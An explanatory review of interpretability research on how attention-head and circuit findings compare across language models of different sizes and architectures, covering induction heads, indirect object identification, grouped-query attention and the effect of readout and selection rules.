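# Comparing attention-head findings across model sizes: the effects of architecture and of the readout

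## Attention heads, model size and how a head's role is measured

An attention head is a unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Small models have a few dozen heads, and larger ones have more than a thousand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that seeks to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, often explain a behaviour by naming the heads responsible for it. They call such a set of parts a circuit. Many of the detailed accounts concern small models. The obvious next step is to look for the same heads in a bigger model, but the results are hard to interpret.

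*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses the same test on several models to find heads that perform induction, the continuation of a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Eleven heads passed in Pythia 410M, an open model with about 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and three passed in Pythia 1B, a model of the same family with more than twice as many parameters. Xu then switched off the heads that had passed in each model. Accuracy on the test prompts fell from 3.7% to zero in the smaller model and from 4.05% to 0.25% in the larger one, so nearly all of each model's already low accuracy depended on those heads.

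The drop from 11 heads in Pythia 410M to 3 in Pythia 1B may mean that the mechanism shrank, but the counts alone are not enough to tell. Pythia 1B has 128 heads in total, compared with 384 in Pythia 410M, and each of its heads is four times as large. The counts also depend on the pass mark, which Xu chose.

### What a head reads and writes

At every token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Its length is the model's width, which is 1,024 numbers in Pythia 410M and 2,048 in Pythia 1B. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Later layers can read both the original token vector and anything earlier layers have added.

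Each layer has an attention part, which holds the heads, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Only the heads move information between positions. A single head works in four steps:

1. From the residual stream at each position it computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The comparison gives a set of weights that add up to one, the attention pattern.
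3. It takes the average of the value vectors under those weights. In symbols, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. The length of $r_i$ is the head dimension.
4. The output projection, a matrix, turns $r_i$ into a vector as long as the residual stream, and the layer adds that vector to the stream at position $i$.

An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, while its values and output projection determine what information it moves from those positions and the direction in which it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. Measuring only attention weights therefore captures only the first.

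Most code joins the result vectors of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large matrix, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues show that this is exactly equivalent to splitting the matrix into equal blocks, one per head, applying each block to its own head's result, and adding the outputs. Researchers can therefore talk about the contribution of a single head, and can remove it separately. Xu, for instance, sets a head's slice of the joined vector to zero just before the output projection and leaves the other heads in the layer unchanged. This still affects later layers, because their input includes the sum of the heads' outputs.

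The joined vector usually has the same length as the residual stream, which gives the relation

width = heads per layer × head dimension.

In GPT-2 small, the number of heads times the width of each head equals the model width (12 × 64 = 768). The mathematics doesn't require this, because the output projection could map a joined vector of any length back to the model width, but Pythia and GPT-2 both follow it. Under this convention, a designer who wants more heads at a fixed model width must make each one narrower.

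Head dimension also limits what one head can do. A head with 64 dimensions can write to the residual stream along at most 64 independent directions, however wide the stream is. Elhage and colleagues give 64 and 128 as common head dimensions. Pythia 410M uses 64 and Pythia 1B uses an unusually large 256, so one head in the 1B model could in principle hold what four heads hold in the 410M model. Whether training uses the extra capacity this way is an empirical question, but because heads differ in size, counting them across models does not compare equal units.

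### Heads that share keys and values

In the attention described so far, each head has its own queries, keys and values. This is called multi-head attention. It makes text generation slow because the hardware has to load the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, and this memory traffic becomes the bottleneck.

Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention as a remedy. It divides the query heads of a layer into groups, and each group shares one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. The method is the same as ordinary multi-head attention when there are as many groups as query heads, and the same as multi-query attention, an older and more drastic method, when there is only one group. Converting Google's T5 XXL model to eight groups only slightly lowered its average score over their test sets, from 47.2 to 47.1, and cut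 the time per sample from 1.51 seconds to 0.28.

The relevant number for any such model is the ratio of query heads to key-value heads, which is 1 in Pythia. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives the counts per layer for three Qwen2.5 models: 14 query heads and 2 key-value heads at 0.5B parameters (a ratio of 7), 12 and 2 at 1.5B (6), and 28 and 4 at 7B (7). The paper also notes that most deployed frontier models now share keys and values in this or some similar way, so a finding from Pythia or GPT-2 will usually have to be shown to hold in models with this kind of sharing before it can be applied to a current system.

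Query heads in the same group share keys and values, but each has its own queries, so it can attend to different tokens, and its own block of the output projection, so it can write in different directions. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, with a total of 784 query heads and 112 key-value heads, so a claim that "one head" carries a behaviour is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of head. Disabling one key-value head in that model changes seven query heads.

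### What "model size" bundles together

The size in a model's name is its parameter count. Designers can reach a given count by adding layers, widening the residual stream, or both, and they can divide the attention parameters among few or many heads.

Pythia is the best place to see this because so much else stays the same. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes of model on the same text, in the same order, with the same batch size, for about 300 billion tokens each. A difference between two Pythia models cannot come from one of them having read something the other had not. The learning rate does vary, from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the two largest. And the shape varies a good deal:

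| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Head dimension | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 48 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 144 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 384 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 128 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 384 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1,024 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |
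| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1,440 |

Layers, width and heads per layer come from Biderman and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from these values. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) lists the same head dimensions and totals for the seven models up to 6.9B.

Pythia 1B has a third as many heads as Pythia 410M, and fewer than Pythia 160M, because it is shallow and has only 8 heads in each layer. The total number of heads in this family therefore rises, drops and rises again as parameter count increases, so a plot of the number of induction heads against parameter count also reflects these changes in the total.

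Some pairs of models in the table are more useful to compare because they share part of their architecture. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width of 2,048 but differ in depth and in heads per layer. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers of 16 heads, but the 1.4B model has twice the width and twice the head dimension. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also have the same number of layers and heads per layer as each other. No pair differs in depth alone, so comparing the released models cannot isolate the effect of depth.

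In other model families, head count and head dimension change differently with model size. Yin and Steinhardt list the four GPT-2 models as having 144, 384, 720 and 1,200 heads, all of dimension 64, so larger GPT-2 models have more heads of the same size. In Qwen2.5, the 0.5B and 1.5B models both have 336 query heads, arranged as 24 layers of 14 and 28 layers of 12. A trend with model size is therefore also a trend with head count in GPT-2, but not necessarily in Pythia or Qwen2.5.

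The models are easy to confuse for two reasons. Biderman and colleagues trained every size twice, once on the Pile (a public collection of English text) and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed, and Yin and Steinhardt used the models trained on the deduplicated copy. The developers also renamed the models in January 2023, when 350M became 410M and 800M became 1B.

### The two test behaviours

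Induction is the simpler of the two behaviours that most of these comparisons use. If a token A followed by a token B has occurred earlier, and A now occurs again, the model should predict B. With the prompt

"The cat sat on the mat. The cat"

the right continuation is "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties, which they test on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. The head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the model's score for that token. The random sequence matters, since no phrase memorised in training can help with it. The mechanism takes at least two heads in different layers. An earlier one, the previous-token head, copies into each position a trace of the token before it. The induction head can then search for "the position whose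 predecessor was A", which is where B stands.

Xu's version places one random pair, A B, in a sequence of 256 tokens and ends it with a second A. The low accuracies at the start of this account come from that design, which gives the model only one earlier example of the pair.

The second behaviour is indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small with prompts of the form

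"When Mary and John went to the store ..."

where the model should answer "Mary". Their usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences it averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes, which together carry out a short procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left. Some heads detect the duplicate, others steer attention away from it, and a last group (the "name movers") copies the surviving name to the output.

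The two tasks use some of the same heads. Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that detect the repeated "John" are induction heads, though here they are not completing a pattern. So a head that passes an induction test may matter in real text for another reason, and a difference in induction heads between two models may also affect their results on the name task.

### Readout, intervention and selection rule

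Every statement of the form "these heads do this" rests on three separate choices.

The readout is the quantity used to score a head, such as its attention to a certain token or the fall in logit difference when the head is removed. The intervention is the change an experimenter makes to a head's activity to find out what depends on it. The selection rule determines which heads to list, based on their scores. It can be a cut-off, a top percentage, or a procedure that adds heads until a target is met.

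Four of the studies above made these choices in four different ways.

| Study | Readout | Intervention | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Attention to the token after the earlier A, relative to a baseline; then accuracy | Zero the head's output | Every head that scores at least 50 times the baseline |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Attention to the same target on repeated random tokens; then few-shot accuracy | Replace the head's output with its average | Top 2% of heads |
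| Wang and colleagues | Change in logit difference | Replace the head's activity with its activity on sentences with three unrelated names | Heads whose effect stands out, traced back from the output |
| Venkatesh (name task) | Fall in logit difference | Ablate heads one after another | Number of heads needed for 80% damage |

Xu uses two readouts, as do Yin and Steinhardt. Both papers use attention to pick the heads and accuracy to test whether those heads matter. Readers need to know which readout a quoted number comes from. For example, the count of 3 induction heads in Pythia 1B is based on attention, while the ablation result describes behaviour.

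Changing only the readout can reverse a conclusion. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output contains a compact summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They removed one kind while sparing the top heads of the other. When they measured accuracy on few-shot tasks in models above 1B parameters, removing induction heads lowered it about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads lowered it severely. When they instead measured how much the model's prediction error fell between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, removing induction heads had the larger effect in the models above 345M. Researchers had called both quantities "in-context learning".

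Xu's written definition of the readout divides a head's attention on the target by the share each position would receive if the head spread its attention evenly. On 256-token sequences this ratio cannot exceed 255, yet Xu reports 681 for a head in a 124M-parameter model. Xu probably divided by the head's measured attention to other positions instead, so anyone who repeats the test from the written formula alone will get different lists of heads.

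The opening case is very sensitive to the rule for selecting heads. Xu chose a cut-off of 50 because removing every head above it reduced Pythia 410M's accuracy to zero, then applied the same cut-off to the 1B models. Pythia 410M has 8 induction heads at a cut-off of 100, while Pythia 1B has 6 at a cut-off of 30 and 11 at a cut-off of 10. If the rule had been to loosen the cut-off for each model until accuracy reached zero, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B would each have 11 induction heads, based on the cut-offs Xu tried.

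I would not build much on that tie, and neither should anyone else.

Xu's test set had 2,000 prompts, so an accuracy of 4.05% is 81 correct answers. With six heads removed, Pythia 1B still answered one prompt correctly (0.05%), and the step from six heads to eleven depends on that one prompt.

A percentage rule has a different weakness, because the number of heads it selects depends only on the model's total. The top 2% is about eight heads in Pythia 410M and two or three in Pythia 1B. The rule therefore cannot show whether a larger model has more induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt used it to compare two kinds of head within each model, where this is not a problem.

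In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices can change the result for a single model by running 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the name task. For each of the 7,561 combinations that yielded a circuit, a fixed program wrote a short statement of where in the model the behaviour is located and how widely it spreads. Two combinations drawn at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

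Fixing the evaluation metric, a choice of readout, brought the disagreement down to 59%, while fixing the kind of ablation left it at 70% and fixing the size threshold left it at 71%. However, the kind of ablation together with the altered prompts it uses accounted for 79% of the variance in circuit size, and the metric for less than 1%. So a mismatch in the intervention is the greatest risk when comparing the number of components in two models, while a mismatch in the readout is the greatest risk when comparing their location.

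These percentages come from one small model and one task, and Mahale's circuits consist of connections between components, which are a finer unit than whole heads. The threshold rule also excluded most combinations for three of the four metrics, so a single metric supplies just over half of the results. A different grid would change the exact figures. *Explanation Multiplicity* is still good evidence that two careful analysts can disagree about the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds a source of disagreement that precedes the others, which is how the analyst divides the model into parts. The architecture has already made that division differently in each model. For example, heads may have 64 dimensions in one model and 256 in the next, or seven query heads may share one set of keys and values.

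## Stating a finding so that it can be compared across sizes

Papers usually identify an attention head by its address, such as layer 9, head 6. Anyone with the same model can find the head from those two numbers, but in another model the head at that address may do something unrelated.

A head's number is arbitrary because a layer sums the outputs of its heads, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. If heads 2 and 6 in a trained model exchange their query, key and value weights and their blocks of the output projection, the model computes exactly what it did before. Which head ends up with a given function depends on the random initialization. Grouped-query attention allows fewer swaps, because a query head can move only within its group or together with the whole group, but the numbering is still arbitrary.

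The layer number does give some information, since layers run in sequence, but the same number can fall at different relative depths in different models. Counting from zero, layer 9 is three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and a quarter of the way through Pythia 12B, which has 36. Pythia 70M has only six layers, so it has no layer 9.

Even within one model, the head at a given address can change its role during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia 160M through its training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Head 6 of layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over the role.

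### Levels of agreement

If addresses do not carry over, it is unclear what it means for two models to have the same circuit. Trott (2025) takes up this question in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, drawing on neurophysiology. Biological networks also vary, and neurophysiologists match cells by function, gene expression, timing and connections. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for language models. The last row of the table adds algorithms, which Tigges and colleagues compare but Trott does not list as an axis.

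| Level | Two findings agree if | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Components in both models meet the same functional definition, wherever they are | All the models have heads that do X |
| Position | The components are in the same layer (absolute) or at the same fraction of the depth (relative) | Heads that do X are halfway up |
| Development | The components appear at a similar point in training | Heads that do X appear after 2 billion tokens |
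| Relation | The components interact with other components in the same way | Heads that do X come in the layer right after heads that do Y |
| Configuration | The components correspond to the same region or structure in the space of weights or activations | Heads that do X occupy region Y of weight space |
| Algorithm | The models go through the same steps in the same order, whichever heads perform them | Both models find the repeated name, then suppress it, then copy the other |

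For Trott, two circuits must at least agree in function to count as doing the same thing, and function is probably the only axis on which they must agree. Agreement on the other axes is extra evidence. He concludes from earlier work that induction heads agree across models in function, development, relation and relative position. Other heads match less consistently. In his own measurements on Pythia, previous-token heads appeared at regular times in training but in irregular places.

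Some levels need care when the models differ in size. Trott's example of a relational claim puts one kind of head in the layer right after another kind, but a deeper model can have the same connection with more layers in between. It is safer to claim a connection that an experimenter has tested by intervening on it. Configuration is harder still to compare, because models of different widths have weight matrices of different shapes, and "the same region" has no meaning until someone defines a mapping between them. Comparing development requires checkpoints saved during training, which Trott concedes are not available for most models.

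### Four tasks in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B

Tigges and colleagues compared Pythia models at several of these levels. They measured behaviour in models of up to 12B parameters and looked for circuits in those from 70M to 2.8B. They left the two largest models out of the circuit search to save computing time. Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints, so they could repeat the search throughout training. They chose four tasks simple enough for small models.

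| Task | Example | Readout | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "John gave a drink to": Mary, not John | Logit difference | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't": he, not she | Logit difference | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17": 33 or above | Probability difference | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": are, not is | Probability difference | 200 |

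The readout changes halfway down because the last two tasks have many right answers, and a logit difference compares one right answer with one wrong one. For the greater-than example, the probability difference is

$$\sum_{y=33}^{99} p(y) - \sum_{y=0}^{32} p(y),$$

the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. It can never exceed 1, whereas a logit difference has no upper limit. Keeping 80% of one is a different demand from keeping 80% of the other, so circuit sizes are comparable between models on one task but not between tasks with different readouts.

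The search for a circuit went as follows:

1. Treat the model as a graph. The nodes are heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge runs from each component's output to the input of every later component.
2. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, for instance by having Mary give the drink.
3. Estimate how much the result would change if one edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt. Testing every edge directly takes too many runs. The method they used, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, multiplies the difference between the edge's two values by a gradient (the rate at which the result responds to a small change). It averages that gradient over several points between the normal and the corrupted input, which makes the estimate more reliable than a gradient taken at one point.
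4. Add edges in order of absolute score, and find the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance while every other edge carries its corrupted value. The search covered circuits from one edge up to 5% of all edges.

The types of component were much the same across sizes. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. The circuits for the greater-than task also contained successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". All models except Pythia 70M ended training with about the same performance on each task.

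Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm only on the name task and only in Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B. They left out Pythia 70M because it never learns the task. They worked out the circuit in Pythia 160M by hand and found the same three steps as in GPT-2 small. Induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the other name. Copy-suppression heads also contribute to the third step by lowering the score of the repeated name. For each step, they divided the effect of the heads in the expected classes by the effect of all heads that could contribute at that step. In every model they tested, the ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not change sharply during training.

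So "the same algorithm" here means that heads of the expected classes produce most of the measured effect at each step. This is decent evidence for the last step but weaker evidence for the first, where a head only had to score above average and pass a manual check of its attention to count as an induction head or a duplicate-token head (one that attends to an earlier copy of the same token). The models also differed in one way, as Pythia 160M's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits.

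Copy-suppression heads have the same function in GPT-2 small and Pythia but opposite effects on the task. In the original GPT-2 small circuit that Wang and colleagues described, these heads hurt performance by suppressing the correct name, whereas in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one.

Individual heads and circuit size were less stable. Heads lost and gained roles during training, more abruptly in the two smallest models. Circuits in larger models tended to have more nodes. The correlation between model size and average node count was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for both the name task and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Tigges and colleagues infer that larger models spread each role over more heads.

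Those correlations deserve caution. Pythia has six sizes between 70M and 2.8B, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result would pass. The node counts are averages over all checkpoints, although Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful. One of the models never learned the name task. Larger Pythia models also mostly have more heads, so a higher node count need not mean that they divide the computation differently.

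They acknowledge that they studied only four easy tasks and a single model family, whose members share architecture and training setup. They say that more complex tasks could allow more than one algorithm.

### Evidence from other families

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied more than one model family in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They gave six models prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and each model got at least 98% right. They then ran each model on a prompt whose answer is "No" while copying in one head's output from the same prompt with the numbers swapped, which makes the answer "Yes". A head's effect is the share of the gap in logit difference between the two runs that this closes, where 0 leaves the "No" run unchanged and 1 reproduces the "Yes" run.

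| Model | Layers | Strongest head (layer.head) | Relative depth | Effect | Effect of next head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 24.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 22.5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18.15 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 15.4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 42 | 25.8 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

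Relative depth here is the layer number, from zero, divided by the number of layers. (For Qwen2.5 7B the paper's running text names head 5 of layer 18, while its table and captions name head 15.)

The addresses differ, but the strongest heads of the four Qwen models all lie between 0.61 and 0.67 of the depth. Bhardia and colleagues also projected the residual stream onto its two directions of greatest variance. In the Qwen models, "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped just before the layer of the strongest head and separated just after it, which suggests that the heads there create the signal. In Llama the prompts had separated by layer 13, two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the strongest head. This suggests that the strongest heads in those two models amplify an existing signal. Gemma's strongest head is at almost the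 same relative depth as the Qwen heads, so heads at similar depths can have different functions.

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen circuit is localised and consistent, while Gemma and Llama spread the work over many heads. Their numbers support this only in part. Gemma's strongest head hardly stands out, but Llama's has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, a wider gap than in any of the Qwen models. The projection is also a limited test, because a plot of the top two directions will not show a signal that lies along a direction of small variance. In each of Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3 1.7B, a single earlier head feeds both of the main heads, with effects of 0.10 to 0.25, but no connection in the results for Qwen3 4B reaches 0.02.

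The design cannot isolate the effect of family either, because Llama and Gemma are the two largest models in the set and the only two labelled as instruction-tuned. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Qwen2.5 7B is nearly as large as the Llama model, but instruction tuning could.

In a much wider survey, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (*Steering off Course*, ACL 2025) tested whether methods that depend on particular internal mechanisms still work on new models. They tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. One of the methods, DoLa, builds on the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer to see which token that layer favours. DoLa boosts tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last, on the theory that factual knowledge enters in later layers. On one metric of a truthfulness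 test, it raised Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52 and Pythia 6.9B from 0.37 to 0.52. It made no difference for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, and it lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46. In the models they plotted, right and wrong answers began to gain probability at the same layer, so contrasting layers does little to separate them.

Their test of function vectors bears more directly on heads. The method averages the outputs of a few selected heads over prompts that contain worked examples of a task, sums the averages, and inserts the result into a prompt with no examples. If a small set of heads carries the task, the model should then perform it. With default settings, 20% of model-task combinations reached at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with five examples in the prompt. Searching over the number of heads, the layer and the strength of the vector raised this to 52%. About 10 heads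 had been enough in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the original work. Mistral 7B (version 0.3) needed 128 heads to name capital cities this way, and kept improving up to 512, half of its heads.

Da Silva and colleagues checked whether features such as the number of layers, heads and key-value heads explained the results, and found no pattern. But the models also differ in data and training, so the survey cannot rule out an effect of architecture. The jump from 20% to 52% shows that the settings caused many of the failures, so a failed intervention is weak evidence that a mechanism is absent. The Mistral result is harder to explain this way, and it is evidence against any general claim that a few heads are enough. Size did seem to matter for task vectors, a related method that copies a whole hidden state instead of selected heads. That method worked reasonably well on all seven models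 with 13 billion parameters or more.

### When the smaller model cannot do the task

The first detailed circuit study of a much larger model had no circuit from a smaller model to compare with. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64), 32 heads, together with 13 feed-forward blocks, supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copies it, using information from earlier heads about which answer is right.

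The standard tools therefore worked at 70 billion parameters. But when the models had to give a letter, the 1B and 7B models of the same family scored at chance level (25% and 26%), while the 70B model scored 68%. Searching the smaller models for "correct letter" heads would not have shown how the mechanism changes with size, because those models do not show the behaviour. Whether a model can do a task also depends on the test. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), which covers four tasks in three models, reports that the name task becomes reliably solvable at about 1B parameters among its models. Tigges and colleagues, however, found the behaviour in Pythia 160M using logit differences.

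Lieberum and colleagues also found that the function of a head depends on the prompts. They reduced the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without lowering performance on ordinary questions labelled A to D. With random capital letters as labels, the same reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the model's loss. Describing the heads as "selecting the correct item in a list" would therefore have been too broad, and any comparison with another model based on that description would have repeated the error.

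### How "consistent" and "inconsistent" can both be right

Xu reports that the number of induction heads stays between 3 and 11 in models from 124M to 1B parameters. Besides the two Pythia models, the set includes OLMo 1B, which has 3 induction heads out of 256 heads, and OLMoE, which has 4 out of 256 and activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Tigges and colleagues report that circuits grow with model size. Both findings can be right because the two studies measure different things. Xu counts heads with one function, identified by a cut-off on attention. Tigges and colleagues count every head and feed-forward block needed to keep 80% of the performance on a whole task. A larger model could therefore have the same few induction heads in a circuit with many more components.

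The titles and abstracts of Tigges and of Bhardia seem to conflict more directly, since Tigges and colleagues report consistency and Bhardia and colleagues warn against assuming it. Tigges and colleagues compared classes of head and the order of steps within the Pythia family. Bhardia and colleagues compared where a signal first appears, and how few heads write it, across three families. Both groups would have to report inconsistency even within a single family if they compared individual heads. Bhardia's four Qwen models look fairly consistent when compared by class of head.

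The size of a circuit's parts also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how similar a model's circuits are for different examples of the same task. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward blocks were by far the most consistent, followed by circuits made of learned features. Circuits made of single neurons were the least consistent on five of six tasks.

### A template for a comparable claim

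A claim that another researcher can test on a different model needs roughly this much:

> On [task and prompts], model A scores [ ] and model B scores [ ]. Heads that [function, with the readout that defines it] have an effect of [ ] in A and [ ] in B under [intervention]. [Selection rule] selects [n of N] heads in A and [m of M] in B, at relative depths of [ ] and [ ]. They receive input from [ ]. They appear after [ ] tokens. The models match at [levels], differ at [levels], and are untested at [levels].

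Filled in from Bhardia's results for two of the Qwen models, it reads:

On prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen2.5 3B each score 99.8%. In each model, the two heads with the largest effects share a layer. Copying in their outputs at the last token, one head at a time, closes 0.32 and 0.28 of the gap in logit difference in the 1.7B model, and 0.37 and 0.20 in the 3B model. These are 2 of the 448 heads in the 1.7B model, at a relative depth of 0.61, and 2 of the 576 in the 3B model, at 0.67. In each model, one earlier head feeds into both. The models agree in function, relative depth and connections, but whether they agree in development and configuration has not been tested.

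The equal counts in this example are not evidence of agreement, because the rule fixed them at two. The claim also does not extend to the whole Qwen family, because in Qwen3 4B the two strongest heads are in different layers and no earlier head has a comparable effect on them.

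## Correcting for width, head count and shared key-value heads

When two models give different lists of heads, the easiest explanations to check are differences in the number of heads, their size, and how they share keys and values, because anyone can look these up before running an experiment.

### One job divided among several heads

In an invented model A, one 256-dimensional head attends to the right name and adds 3.0 to the logit difference. In model B, four 64-dimensional heads attend to the same position, and each carries a quarter of the value vector. Their outputs sum to exactly the vector that A's head writes. If they contribute equally, each adds 0.75 to the logit difference.

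A researcher who lists every head that adds at least 1.0 will find one head in A and none in B, although the two layers do the same thing. Other rules give other answers:

| Rule | Heads listed in A | Heads listed in B |
|---|---|---|
| Adds at least 1.0 to the logit difference | 1 | 0 |
| Adds at least 0.5 to the logit difference | 1 | 4 |
| Puts at least half its attention on the right name | 1 | 4 |

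The last row differs from the others because dividing a head's output does not weaken its attention. Smaller heads therefore lengthen a list based on attention, but they can lengthen or shorten a list based on effect.

The division is exact only if 64 dimensions are enough to compute the attention pattern. The queries and keys shrink along with the values, so if A's head needs more than 64 dimensions to pick out the name, no single head in B can reproduce its attention pattern. B would then have to solve the task some other way, which would be a real difference in mechanism.

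The example also relies on direct contributions to the logit difference, which add up if the scale in the model's final normalisation step is held fixed. The effects of removing heads may not add up. Xu trained a model of 51 million parameters to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. Removing four of its heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.25, which sum to 0.37. Removing all four at once lowered it by 0.69.

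### A list of fixed length

A rule such as "take the ten strongest heads" selects a smaller share of the heads in a model that has more of them. Ten heads are 3% of the 336 query heads in Qwen2.5 0.5B but 0.2% of the 5,120 in Qwen2.5 72B.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) applied this rule to 22 models to study how a model's own earlier answer influences its next one. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", asked a second question such as "Is chess a game?", and measured how far the first answer shifted the log-odds of answering "Yes" to the second. The study used 3,600 such pairs of questions about 120 subjects.

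Armstrong used half of the subjects to rank the heads by attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effect of copying a head's output from one run to another. On the other half, Armstrong copied the outputs of the top ten heads from the "Yes" run into the "No" run. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, this reproduced 1.06 to 1.44 times the full shift. A value above 1 means the remaining heads push the other way. In the two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, the ten heads reproduced 0.40 and 0.28 of the shift. Ten random heads never reproduced more than 0.10. Armstrong concludes that the reading of the earlier answer spreads over more heads as models grow.

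The table estimates how much of this could come from the choice of ten heads. The head totals are those of the released models. The last column gives the calculated share that ten heads would carry if every model used the same fraction of its heads as the 0.5B model and those heads contributed equally.

| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | Query heads | Ten heads as a share | Effect carried by ten heads | Expected from equal fractions |
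|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 336 | 3.0% | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 1.5B | 336 | 3.0% | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| 3B | 576 | 1.7% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 7B | 784 | 1.3% | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 14B | 1,920 | 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 32B | 2,560 | 0.4% | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 72B | 5,120 | 0.2% | 0.28 | 0.07 |

So the fixed list length could account for the entire fall. The simple calculation comes close to the measured values at 3B and 7B, but from 14B upwards the ten heads carry several times more than it predicts. If the behaviour instead needed the same number of heads at every size, ten heads would still carry all of it in the larger models, and the whole fall would be due to a change in mechanism. Results from a single list length cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

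Relative to the average head, the effect even looks more concentrated in the 72B model. Each of its ten heads carries about 143 times an equal share of the effect, compared with 36 times in the 0.5B model. But this comparison is unfair in the other direction, against the small model. It has 336 heads, so ten heads that carry exactly the whole effect reach only 34 times an equal share, which leaves the small model no room to score higher.

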